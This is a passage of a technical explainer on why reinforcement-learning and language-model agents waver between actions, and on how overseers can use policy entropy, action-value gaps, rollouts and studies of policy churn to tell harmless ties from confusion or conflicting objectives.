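# When an agent wavers between actions: telling harmless ties from confusion and conflicting objectives

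## What does it mean for an agent to waver, and what can cause it?

An AI agent is a program that observes its situation, takes an action, and then observes what has changed before it acts again. Examples include game-playing systems, warehouse robots, and language models that search files or send emails for a user. An agent wavers when it takes one action about half the time and another the rest of the time, or when it keeps switching between the two. An overseer, the person or system that watches the agent and can question, correct or stop it, has reason to care about the cause. The two actions may be equally good, in which case the wavering is harmless. But the agent may instead lack the knowledge to tell which action is better, or have several objectives that favour different actions. All three causes can produce exactly the same behaviour.

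### Basic terms

The vocabulary for describing wavering comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from reward, a number that scores what happens at each step. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, or as much of it as the agent can observe. An action is a move available in that state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under some policies, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, while others spread the probability over several actions.

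Reward often arrives late. A chess program may get none until the game ends, so the immediate reward for a move is a poor guide to how good the move was. Researchers therefore work with the action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. If Q is 5 for turning left and 3 for turning right, turning left leads on average to two more units of reward over the rest of the task. Agents rarely have the true Q-values, so they work from estimates, which can be wrong.

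Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. For a state s,

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A policy that always takes the same action has zero entropy, a 90/10 split between two actions has about 0.47 bits, and a 50/50 split has 1 bit, the most that two actions allow.

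### Where wavering shows up

An overseer who can read the policy directly may find that it assigns 50% probability each to actions A and B in a single decision, before the agent has acted.

Wavering can also appear over time, as when a robot edges left, then right, then left again. A policy split evenly between left and right will do this by chance if it makes a fresh random draw at every step. A deterministic policy can do it too, even though its entropy is zero at every step. Stepping left changes the state slightly, the policy selects right in the new state, and stepping right brings the robot back to where it began.

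The overseer can also look for wavering by putting the agent in the same state many times and counting how often it takes each action, or by comparing several copies of the agent trained separately from different random starting points. Comparing copies can mislead, because half of them may always choose A and the other half always B, which makes the group look evenly split although no single copy wavers.

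For language-model agents, repeated runs are often the only evidence of wavering, because an outside observer cannot always see the probabilities. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four such agents ten times each, with identical input, on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. They answered 82–87% correctly on questions where they followed at most two sequences, but only 41–65% where they followed four or more. Mehta treats the variation as a sign of uncertainty. This holds up reasonably well on average, though part of the link arises because hard questions cause both variation and errors. With difficulty held constant, the link disappeared for one of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mehta attributes to that model getting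 most questions right anyway. Variation is much weaker evidence in a single case, because on 8–38% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent followed four or more sequences and its most common answer was still correct.

It also matters whether an agent varies its choice of tools or only the details of how it uses them. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office-style tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Details such as search terms and message wording were less consistent, at 0.69. Only variation in the choice of tools was significantly linked to success. Combinations of model and task with stable tool sequences ended correctly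 90% of the time, against 61% for the rest. Both kinds of variation were largest on requests that Yagubyan deliberately left vague, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, where several strategies were valid. An agent that varies on such requests may be choosing among equally good plans, or it may not know what the user wants.

### How values turn into probabilities

The standard model of a noisy choice is the softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ):

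π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) recounts, the formula has separate origins in Duncan Luce's work on choice, Daniel McFadden's economics and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. With only two actions it reduces to a statement about odds:

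π(A)/π(B) = exp((Q(A) − Q(B))/τ)

So the split depends on the temperature and the value gap (the difference between the two action values). The agent almost always takes the better action when the temperature is near zero, even if the gap is small, but chooses almost at random when the temperature is very high, even if the gap is large.

*The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) has numbers that illustrate how temperature affects choice. If two actions have values of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent takes the better one more than 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 52% of the time at a temperature of 10. If the values are 0.51 and 0.49, it takes the better one 55% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 98% of the time at 0.005. Depending on the temperature, an agent can therefore choose almost at random when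 the gap in values is large, or almost always choose the better action when the gap is tiny.

The softmax rule gives an exact 50/50 split only when the two values are equal, but an overseer who counts choices can't easily tell an exact split from a slight tilt. If the true probability is 52.4%, it takes roughly 1,600 runs for the usual 95% margin of error to shrink to 2.4 percentage points, the size of the tilt.

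More data cannot separate value from temperature, because behaviour depends only on their ratio. Doubling every value and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that a highly rational agent in a low-stakes game is indistinguishable from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. An overseer who knows the temperature, perhaps because the designers set it, can use the formula to calculate the gap in value between the actions from their probabilities. Without the temperature, a near-even split could reflect a small gap or a large one.

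Language models add a complication. Developers who fine-tune them with reinforcement learning often penalise the model for drifting away from its original version, and then the original habits enter the formula as well. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives the form, where π₀ is the original policy:

log(π(A)/π(B)) = (Q(A) − Q(B))/τ + log(π₀(A)/π₀(B))

Suppose the original model favoured B by 20 to 1, and the values learned in fine-tuning favour A by three times the temperature. Since exp(3) is about 20, the two terms cancel and the agent splits evenly between A and B, despite the clear difference in their learned values.

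### Ordinary sources of randomness

Much wavering comes from training methods that deliberately encourage it. Many methods add an entropy bonus, so that the agent maximises reward plus α times its policy entropy, where α is a number the designers choose. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions and tends to make learning more stable. Taricco (2026) explains in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of entropy's many roles in the field, that the best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). This is the softmax rule with α as the temperature, except that Q now includes future entropy bonuses as well as future reward. Some methods also set a minimum average entropy. If the policy's entropy falls below it, the algorithm raises α until the policy spreads out again. An agent trained this way may waver partly because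 training enforced that minimum.

Randomness can also be the right strategy. A poker player who always bluffs in a certain position becomes predictable, so good play means bluffing with some intermediate probability. Similarly, if an agent's sensors cannot distinguish two places that need opposite moves, choosing randomly between the moves may work better than always making the same one.

Sampling noise can also make a language model waver. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from a probability distribution, and a temperature setting controls how widely it draws. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, the default at most providers, and Mehta used 0.7. A single early draw can send the agent down a different path. In Yagubyan's runs, 60% of the first divergences happened within the first two steps.

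### Three cases with the same entropy

Suppose the agent does compare two actions by their average value. A hospital robot delivering medicine can take corridor A or corridor B, and it takes each one half the time. It could do this for any of three reasons.

In the tie, both corridors are clear and equally long. In the confusion case, an obstacle blocks one corridor, and the robot assigns equal probability to each being blocked. In the conflict case, the robot has all the relevant information, but corridor A is fast and full of frail patients, corridor B is slow and empty, and the designers gave speed and safety equal weight.

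| Case | Value of A | Value of B | Average value of each | Chance of A | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Confusion | 10 if hypothesis 1 is true, 0 if hypothesis 2 is true | 0 if hypothesis 1 is true, 10 if hypothesis 2 is true | 5 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Conflict | 10 on speed, 0 on safety | 0 on speed, 10 on safety | 5 | 50% | 1 bit |

Confusion and conflict can lead to the same calculation, ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the robot's average alone can't be used to tell them apart. In the confusion case, the ½ is a probability, and finding out where the obstacle is would change it. In the conflict case, the ½ is a judgement about how much safety matters compared with speed, which inspecting the corridors would not settle.

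Because the averages are equal, the softmax rule gives 50/50 in all three cases at any temperature. Entropy is a function of those probabilities and nothing else, so it must come out the same too. So must any other score that takes only the probabilities as input. Repeated runs do not help either, since a thousand runs from the same starting point would produce the same pattern of coin tosses in every case. Nor does it matter much that the robot averages. If it picked one hypothesis at random and acted on it, or one objective at random, it would still split evenly. (A robot that remembered the outcome of its first trip would stop wavering in the confusion case, but that is too late for an overseer who has to decide before the trip.)

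The consequences differ in the three cases. In the tie, either choice is worth 5. The confused robot will get 10 or 0, but could have been sure of 10 if it had known where the obstacle was. In the conflict case, the robot gives up one objective entirely whichever way it goes.

### Reading entropy as uncertainty

Some tools nevertheless treat a spread-out policy as a sign that the agent needs help. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) labelled states "uncertain" when the agent's choices in them were widely dispersed, and proposed using such states as occasions to ask a user for help or give the agent more training. Its example is a commander of military units that meets a larger enemy force than it ever saw in training. This commander is confused, and dispersion may well detect that. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) describes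 a later toolkit that turns the idea into a score called Confidence. The toolkit divides the policy entropy by its maximum, doubles the result and subtracts it from one, so the score runs from 1 when the agent always picks the same action to −1 when all actions are equally likely. The robot in the corridor would score −1 in all three cases.

The toolkit's own results show that Confidence can be a poor guide to competence. One test agent performed very well at controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, yet its average Confidence was −0.8 (the toolkit uses a related measure of spread for continuous actions such as joint torques). Confidence in the foot joint was lowest while the robot was in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. A separate score, which compares the predictions of several models to estimate how well the agent knows its environment, was close to its maximum.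 Part of the low Confidence may reflect the training objective, because Sequeira and Gervasio trained the agent with a method that includes an entropy bonus. Their agent for the strategy game StarCraft II had a middling Confidence of about 0 but achieved its main goal in only 36% of games. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an overseer who relied on Confidence alone would have spent more time on the Hopper agent, which needed less oversight.

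Entropy can still help detect trouble, to some extent. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied when a robot arm controlled by a vision-and-language model should ask for help. A simple entropy threshold called for help at about 12% of the steps in failed attempts and 3% in successful ones. A small classifier caught failures better, calling for help at 47% of the steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones. It tracked how entropy and other uncertainty measures changed from token to token, and was trained on steps labelled by an expert. The classifier predicts whether the robot needs help but doesn't identify the reason.

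The ambiguity is worse with text, because entropy over tokens mixes choices of wording with choices of action. A model split evenly between starting a message with "Hi" and "Hello" can have the same one bit of entropy as a model split evenly between deleting a file and keeping it. Taricco notes that in reasoning models, high token entropy may mark a real fork in the argument or only uncertainty about phrasing and format. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) attributes the problem to the entropy formula, which ignores what the tokens mean and so cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from harmless variety.

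An overseer who sees an agent waver therefore has to find out why, and then whether stepping in would lead to a better outcome than leaving the agent alone. The overseer can't identify the cause from the action probabilities and needs other evidence, such as the gap between the actions' estimated values, the disagreement among several models, the actions' values under each objective, or the agent's response to a small change in the options. An agent can also waver for more than one reason at once. For example, a robot may be unsure which corridor is blocked and also have to trade speed against safety on the same trip.

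## How large is the difference in value between the actions?

If two actions lead to nearly the same total reward, it hardly matters which one a wavering agent takes. An overseer can therefore begin by comparing the action values. The value gap in a state s is the value of the best action minus the value of the second-best:

gap(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

Researchers usually call the difference in value between the best action, a₁, and the runner-up, a₂, the action gap. A near-tie is a state in which this gap is too small to matter. The definition suits an agent that wavers between its two best actions. If the agent wavers between two poor ones, the overseer should also compare both with the best action, because two equally bad actions also have no difference in value.

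### Critical states

Other measures compare the best action with the worst, or with the average of all the actions. They can give quite different results. Suppose a robot can go left, right or straight on, and there may be a pillar ahead:

| Situation | Left | Right | Straight on | Value gap | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
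| Pillar ahead | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Pillar ahead, right side blocked | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |

If only the pillar is in the way, the robot can safely choose left or right by tossing a coin, provided it does not hit the pillar while deciding. If the right side is also blocked, a coin toss leads to a disastrous choice half the time. The best-minus-worst difference is 5 in both situations, so it measures whether the state is dangerous, but not whether it is dangerous to waver between left and right.

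The best-minus-average measure comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They wanted to help people decide how far to trust a robot by showing them its critical states, the few situations in which it matters greatly what the robot does. They gave two definitions of a critical state. Under the policy-based definition, the policy entropy is below a threshold, meaning that the robot strongly prefers a few actions. Under the value-based definition, the best action value exceeds the average by more than a threshold.

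The two definitions ought to agree for their robots, because training that rewards entropy should make a robot act randomly where the choice makes little difference and purposefully where it makes a lot. In practice, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment. They mention action clipping, in which the environment replaces any out-of-range command with the nearest permitted one. A car's policy could then spread its probability over many extreme steering commands that all produce the same full left turn, so its entropy would be high even though the car always did the same thing. The paper has no figures on how often this happened, so the preference for action values rests on practical experience.

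Huang and colleagues also ran two online studies of how people respond to critical states. The first used the video game Pong and had 72 participants. Some saw only the policy's win rate of 95%. Others saw a hand-assembled set of critical states, in most cases with a deliberate error. All participants then decided whether to take over from the policy in six game positions. People who had seen the policy make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less, but missing or superfluous critical states had no significant effect on stated trust. Many people also took over needlessly. Almost half did so in critical positions even after seeing the policy handle similar ones correctly.

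The second study, with 60 participants, used critical states computed from learned action values. The researchers trained two policies to steer a simulated car, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often (once per 700 and once per 640 time steps), but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw both policies in ten critical states, in randomly chosen states, or in one minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the less-trained policy. They also reported less trust in it, but that difference wasn't significant. So action values picked out informative states, at least in a simple driving task. The study didn't compare these states with states picked by entropy.

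### Gap against noise

Agents work from estimated values, so their errors matter as well as the gap between the actions' true values. Farahmand (2011) analysed the case of two actions in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that takes the action with the higher estimate will choose correctly if each estimate is off by less than half the gap. With true values of 5 and 3, for instance, errors below 1 keep the first estimate above 4 and the second below 4. Larger errors may lead the agent to the worse action, but it then loses only the difference between the two true values.

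When the gap in value between actions is larger, an agent is less likely to choose the wrong one, but the mistake does more harm, as Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) explain in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*. They used this idea in training by penalising a wrong choice in proportion to the gap instead of treating all wrong choices alike. The link between the size of the gap and the likelihood of a mistake may also help explain policy churn, in which an agent's preferred actions keep changing during training.

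The same reasoning explains why agents often perform well with poor value estimates. Farahmand proved that the loss from acting on the estimates is at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the largest error in the estimated values and ζ describes how rare small gaps are. Specifically, the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times t^ζ. If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In a test problem with 500 states in a row, the loss shrank much faster than the error. At the rates Farahmand reports, when the error fell to 1/100 of its original size, the loss would fall to about 1/5,000.

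*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) describes three cases. If the gap in value between the actions is much larger than the noise in the estimates, the agent nearly always identifies the better action. If the gap is much smaller than the noise, the agent often gets it wrong but loses little. The loss is serious only when the gap and the noise are of similar size and neither is small.

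A short calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the error in the estimated difference follows a bell curve, and the agent takes whichever action looks better:

| True gap | Noise (standard deviation) | Chance of the wrong action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 0.0075 | 0.01 | 23% | 0.0017 |

For an agent that always takes the better-looking action, the expected loss is greatest when the gap is about three-quarters of the noise, and even then it is only 17% of the noise. An agent that splits its choices evenly loses half the gap on average, however good its estimates are. If a high temperature causes the split, wavering can lose a lot of value in a state with a large gap.

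Fox and colleagues warn that errors can spread between states, because an agent's estimate for one state depends on its estimates for the states that follow. A clearly inferior action can therefore look best if it leads to a part of the environment that the agent overrates.

### When the agent repeats the mistake

The optimal action value assumes that the agent takes a given action once and then acts optimally at every later step. The gap between two actions' optimal values therefore measures the loss from a single mistake, but a wavering agent may repeat that mistake many times.

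Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door ten steps away, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by a discount factor of 0.99. Walking straight there is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If the robot first steps back, it arrives after twelve steps, which is worth 0.99¹², or about 0.886. The gap is 0.018, only 2% of the value, and an overseer might well dismiss it as a near-tie. But a robot that steps back and forth forever never reaches the door and loses the whole 0.904, even though no single step back lowers the value by more than 0.02. Without discounting, a late reward would count as much as an early one, so the gap would be exactly zero, but a robot that never reached the door would still get no reward.

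Random wavering is less extreme but still causes a large loss. If the robot tosses a coin at every step, in a corridor that extends endlessly behind it, it eventually reaches the door. By then the reward is worth only about 0.24 on average, so the loss is about 37 times the gap.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point with an agent that can eat cake. Each time the agent eats, it has a 50% chance of ending up permanently in a bad state. Eating once and then abstaining lowers its expected return by a small amount ε, while eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the second loss is only about twice the first, because the agent soon lands in the bad state and can't repeat the mistake. The paper widens the gap in this example by changing how the agent learns action values. If an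 action leaves the agent where it was, the agent calculates that action's value as if it will take the same action again. This change would not help the robot in the corridor, whose position changes at every step, unless the designers treated neighbouring positions as a single state.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that the action gap covers deviating from the best action "just once", and proposes a policy gap instead. It compares the agent's policy π with every policy π′ that chooses a different action in state s, and takes the smallest difference in value:

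policy gap(s) = min |V(s; π) − V(s; π′)|

V(s; π) is the total future reward expected from state s under policy π. Each alternative policy is fixed, so it takes the different action every time it returns to s. In the corridor, a policy that steps back at a given spot never gets past it, so the policy gap ten steps from the door is the full 0.904. If a second, equally short corridor led from that spot to the door, the policy gap would be zero, as it should be for a harmless tie.

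The policy gap is harder to compute because it involves whole policies. Denis measured it only in a toy problem where the agent can stay beside a tiny reward or travel to a large one. The learner settled for the tiny reward in all five runs with a policy gap of about 0.0005, and found the large one in all five runs with a gap of about 0.0025. The two sets of runs also differed in discount factor and error tolerance, so the gap may not be the only reason for the different results.

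Another way to allow for repetition is to measure how much reward the agent loses if random actions replace its own for n steps in a row. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) calls this true criticality. In the arcade game Beamrider, a single random action usually had very little effect on one agent's score, but sixteen in a row usually lowered it. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality can be low in the situations where the agent most needs help, because an agent that is already about to fail has little reward left to lose.

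### Using learned values

Some agents learn action values during training, and the overseer can subtract one action's value from the other's. If the agent has learned only the value of each state, the overseer can simulate each action for one step, add any reward received to the value of the resulting state, and compare the totals.

Learned values can be good overall and still estimate the gap between two actions poorly, since that gap is often a small difference between two much larger numbers. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied language-model agents that repair faults in a simulated computer network. The network was simple enough that they could count exactly how many repairs it still needed after each action. They trained a classifier to predict whether an agent would eventually succeed, and it scored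 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet when an action changed the number of repairs needed, the classifier's prediction moved in the right direction only 59% of the time. *VinePPO* (2024) reports a similar problem in language models that solve mathematical problems. The value network that a standard training method builds alongside the model ranked candidate steps barely better than chance.

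Noise also makes gaps look larger than they are. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which Fox and colleagues compare to the "winner's curse" in auctions. If two actions are exactly equal and each estimate has independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate exceeds the lower by about 1.1 on average. An overseer will therefore almost never see a true tie as a gap of zero.

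### Using rollouts

Many language-model agents have no value function. The overseer can instead save the agent's situation, force the agent to take action A, let it continue to the end of the task and record the result. Each such run is called a rollout. After many rollouts from A and many from B, the difference between the average results is an estimate of the gap in value. Experiments that test the effect of intervening use a similar method, replaying agents from a saved point. The saved situation has to include the conversation so far and any files or databases the agent can change, so in practice the overseer needs a sandbox.

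For a task that the agent either completes or fails, the action value can be the probability of success after taking the action, as in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026). But success may not be enough, because two actions might succeed equally often even though one of them sometimes deletes a customer's data. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) runs rollouts for every permitted action and also records their cost and any critical errors.

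Token probabilities can't replace rollouts, because two tokens can be almost equally probable but lead to outcomes of different value. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) applied small disturbances to a simulated committee of language models at points where the two most likely next tokens were almost equally probable. In 15 runs the disturbance changed the text and the discussion that followed, but it changed the final decision in only three of them. The probabilities alone would not have identified the three near-ties that affected the decision.

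A common shortcut, described in *AgentPRM* (2025), gives an action a value of 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds. This distorts the difference in value between actions. With eight rollouts, an action that succeeds only 10% of the time would get a 1 more often than not, the same value as an action that always succeeds. Averaging the results avoids this.

The estimate also depends on which agent continues the task after the forced action. Labarta and colleagues tried rollouts with Qwen3-14B, which performed middlingly in their tests. They took 102 actions that had changed the number of repairs needed, ran the agent four times from the state before each action and four times from the state after it, and compared the success rates. The difference was zero for 75 of the actions, including all 19 that had damaged the network. The agent failed all four runs from 85 of the 102 states before the action,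 so further damage could not lower its success rate.

The dithering robot has the same problem. If it always undoes its last step, rollouts that continue with its own policy return zero after both a step forward and a step back. The estimated gap is therefore zero, even though the robot is losing all the reward it could earn. Letting a more capable agent finish the task would reveal the difference. *ProAct* (2026) instead lets a random policy finish, which is very fast. This estimates the action's value to an agent that acts randomly from then on, which may differ greatly from its value to the real agent.

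### How many rollouts?

Labarta and colleagues note that a success rate estimated from n rollouts has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). The 95% margin of error for the difference between two such rates is then at most about 1.4/√n. With four rollouts of each action, the margin can be as large as 0.69, too wide to distinguish an action that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 25% of the time.

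Shrinking the margin to the size of the gap g takes about 2/g² rollouts from each action. Even then, a real gap of that size would stand out from the noise only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 4/g²:

| Gap in success probability | Rollouts per action for a margin equal to the gap | Rollouts per action for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
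| 0.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

*Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more conservative bound that holds for any rewards within a fixed range. For a gap of 0.1, the bound requires about 880 rollouts per action to guarantee with 95% confidence that both estimates are off by less than half the gap, which is Farahmand's condition for choosing correctly.

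The table shows worst cases, since outcomes vary less when the success rate is near 0 or 1. Grushin and colleagues reduce the number of trials by checking the margin after each one and stopping once it is small enough. Rollouts are still slow. According to *ProAct*, even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs three to six seconds per step. At four seconds per step, 100 rollouts of 20 steps from each of two actions would take about four and a half hours if run one after another. Labarta and colleagues estimated that four rollouts per state, for every action in their data, would take about 6,000 hours on a graphics processor. An overseer can run rollouts like these for a few important states but not for every step.

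### Error bars and scale

Without an error bar, an estimated gap near zero could mean that the actions are equally good or that there were too few rollouts to detect a difference. For example, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two groups of states in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using 1,024 rollouts from 64 saved states. The agent's actions were clearly more varied in one group than in the other. But the estimated difference in how much the action values varied was −0.08, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.20, so the data don't show whether the choice of action mattered more in one group than in the other.

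An overseer can call a state a near-tie only if the whole interval for the gap lies below the smallest difference that matters. If that difference is 0.05, an estimated gap of 0.01 ± 0.02 is good evidence of a near-tie. An estimate of 0.01 ± 0.3 is too uncertain to settle the question, so the overseer should run more rollouts or treat it as open.

The smallest difference that matters depends on the units of reward, which designers choose fairly freely. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) multiplied all the rewards in a task by 100. This made every gap between action values 100 times larger but hardly changed the agent's performance. Dividing the gap by the highest action value does not solve the problem, because when they added 100 to every action value, this relative gap shrank and performance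 again hardly changed.

Rewriting the reward for the same task can matter just as much. In an example from *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), the gap was about 0.0024 when the agent received a reward at the goal, 0.0485 when it received a penalty for every step, and 0.0509 with both. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, only the first gap would count as a near-tie. It is safer to express the gap in units that people can judge, such as the probability of success, minutes of delay or money, though the overseer must still decide whose values to use.

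### The three corridor cases

For the hospital robot that splits its choices evenly between corridors A and B, the value gap is zero in all three cases because both corridors have the same average value. In the confusion and conflict cases, the averages are equal because differences of 10 in opposite directions cancel out.

Rollouts would also give a difference of about zero if the simulator placed the obstacle at random, in line with the robot's beliefs, and scored each trip with the designers' equal weights. More rollouts would only shrink the error bar around zero. In the confusion case, a simulator with the obstacle in its true place would show a difference of 10, but its builder would already need to know which corridor was blocked.

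## Do trained agents waver only where nothing is at stake?

One common training method can make an agent waver in a state where the choice matters a great deal, so an overseer can't always treat wavering as a sign that the choice doesn't matter. If trained agents wavered only in near-ties, the overseer could skip most of the work of estimating value gaps. There is a decent argument that they do, at least for game-playing agents, but experiments support it only in part.

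### Why jitter might be harmless

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning look twitchy. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, jerks its paddle back and forth in Breakout even when the ball is far away. At those moments, moving left, moving right and staying put all have about the same value. The agent has no energy to save unless its designers include a cost of movement in the reward, and "do nothing" takes the same amount of computation as any other action. People often take the twitching for stupidity because an animal that trembled all day would waste energy and might injure itself.

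If this is right, jitter should fade when movement is penalized or a wrong move becomes dangerous. There is weak evidence for this from videos, where the Breakout paddle seems to move more smoothly when the ball is close. Roboticists also often add small penalties for abrupt changes of action to get smoother movement, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that jitter occurs only in near-ties.

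Jitter can also be useful. A motor that alternates between full power and off can have much the same effect as one running steadily at half power, so rapid switching may not lower the reward if the reward ignores energy use.

The main objection is that switching between actions can be a sign of poor value estimates. If left is clearly the best move, it should still be the best move when one pixel changes shade. If the agent switches anyway, its estimates fluctuate more than its situation does, and the same flaw may affect its important decisions. Frequent switching may also slow learning, because it makes it harder to work out which action led to the reward.

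Both sides could be right about different states. A small error can flip the agent's preference in a near-tie. Flips in states with a large value gap require large errors and are much more worrying, so it helps to know where the flips occur.

### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an agent's preferred action changes during training. They looked at the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. For two policies π and π′, they defined the change in a state s as

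W(π, π′|s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where the sum runs over all actions. For greedy policies, W is 1 if the preferred action has changed and 0 if it has not. Its average over many states is the share of states in which the agent has changed its preference.

Schaul and colleagues studied two agents on 15 Atari games: DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They compared each agent's network before and after a single learning update, using states from the agent's stored experience. One update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, even though each DoubleDQN update used only 32 stored steps. At a rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preference about a million times in the average state.

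Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

Churn continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where DoubleDQN's play was arguably optimal by late training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Most of these changes can't have been improvements, and they can't have done much harm either, since the score stayed flat. R2D2's policy was generally not much further from the starting policy after 100 updates than after 20, which suggests that the agent kept flipping its preferred action in a limited set of states.

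Churn can help during training. DoubleDQN normally explores by taking a random action 1% of the time, but it still learned well in many games without any random actions, because its changing preferences gave it enough variety. When it took no random actions and chose its moves using an old copy of its network, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so the agent needed far less churn than it produced.

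### What makes preferences flip?

Churn is more than trivial switching between buttons with the same effect. Atari has 18 possible actions, but in Pong only moving up, moving down and staying still matter. Schaul and colleagues found about as much churn when agents could use all 18 actions as when they had only the useful ones. When they gave R2D2 three copies of every action, it switched mostly between actions that do different things rather than between copies of the same action.

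Such switches can still be harmless. Up and down are different moves in Pong, but they may be worth the same while the ball is travelling away from the paddle. An agent can change its policy a great deal without performing worse if many states are like this.

Small gaps explained more of the churn. The researchers trained some agents with Advantage Learning, which Bellemare and colleagues proposed for widening the gap. It lowers the estimated value of every action the agent ranks below its top choice. Churn fell substantially, as expected if most flips occur where the estimates are close.

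But a small estimated gap does not prove that little is at stake, because the estimate also depends on how the agent learns. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) illustrates this with a walk along a row of 11 states. The average gap was 1.65 with ordinary learning and 163.33 with Advantage Learning, although the rewards were identical. Advantage Learning also took 138 rounds to find the best policy, compared with 78 for ordinary learning. Early on, the agent wrongly preferred to go right in many states, and Advantage Learning then lowered the estimated value of going left, the correct move. Widening the gap can therefore make an agent more decisive while it is still wrong.

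Two other explanations for churn failed. An agent's changing policy alters the data it collects, which might drive further changes, so Schaul and colleagues continued training DoubleDQN on data from a frozen policy, but churn stayed high. It also stayed high when the agent learned to predict observed returns instead of targets based on its own shifting estimates. Freezing every layer of the network except the last, so that the agent could only reweight fixed features, cut churn dramatically. The researchers concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can shift the values of all actions in all states.

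The most direct evidence comes from Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Catch is small enough that the true action values can be computed. Across 1,000 training runs, long after the agent had mastered the game, most churn occurred in states where the true gap between action values was zero, such as when the ball was still high up. Churn became increasingly rare in states where the agent had to make a particular move to catch the ball. So a well-trained agent in a simple game does waver mostly where nothing is at stake. This pattern was weaker earlier in training, and the Atari experiments include no similar comparison with true gaps.

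Low churn is not a sign of competence, either. In the game Freeway, one of three DoubleDQN runs learned to play well and the other two collapsed to a score of zero. The collapsed agents had much less churn than the good one.

### Does churn matter once training ends?

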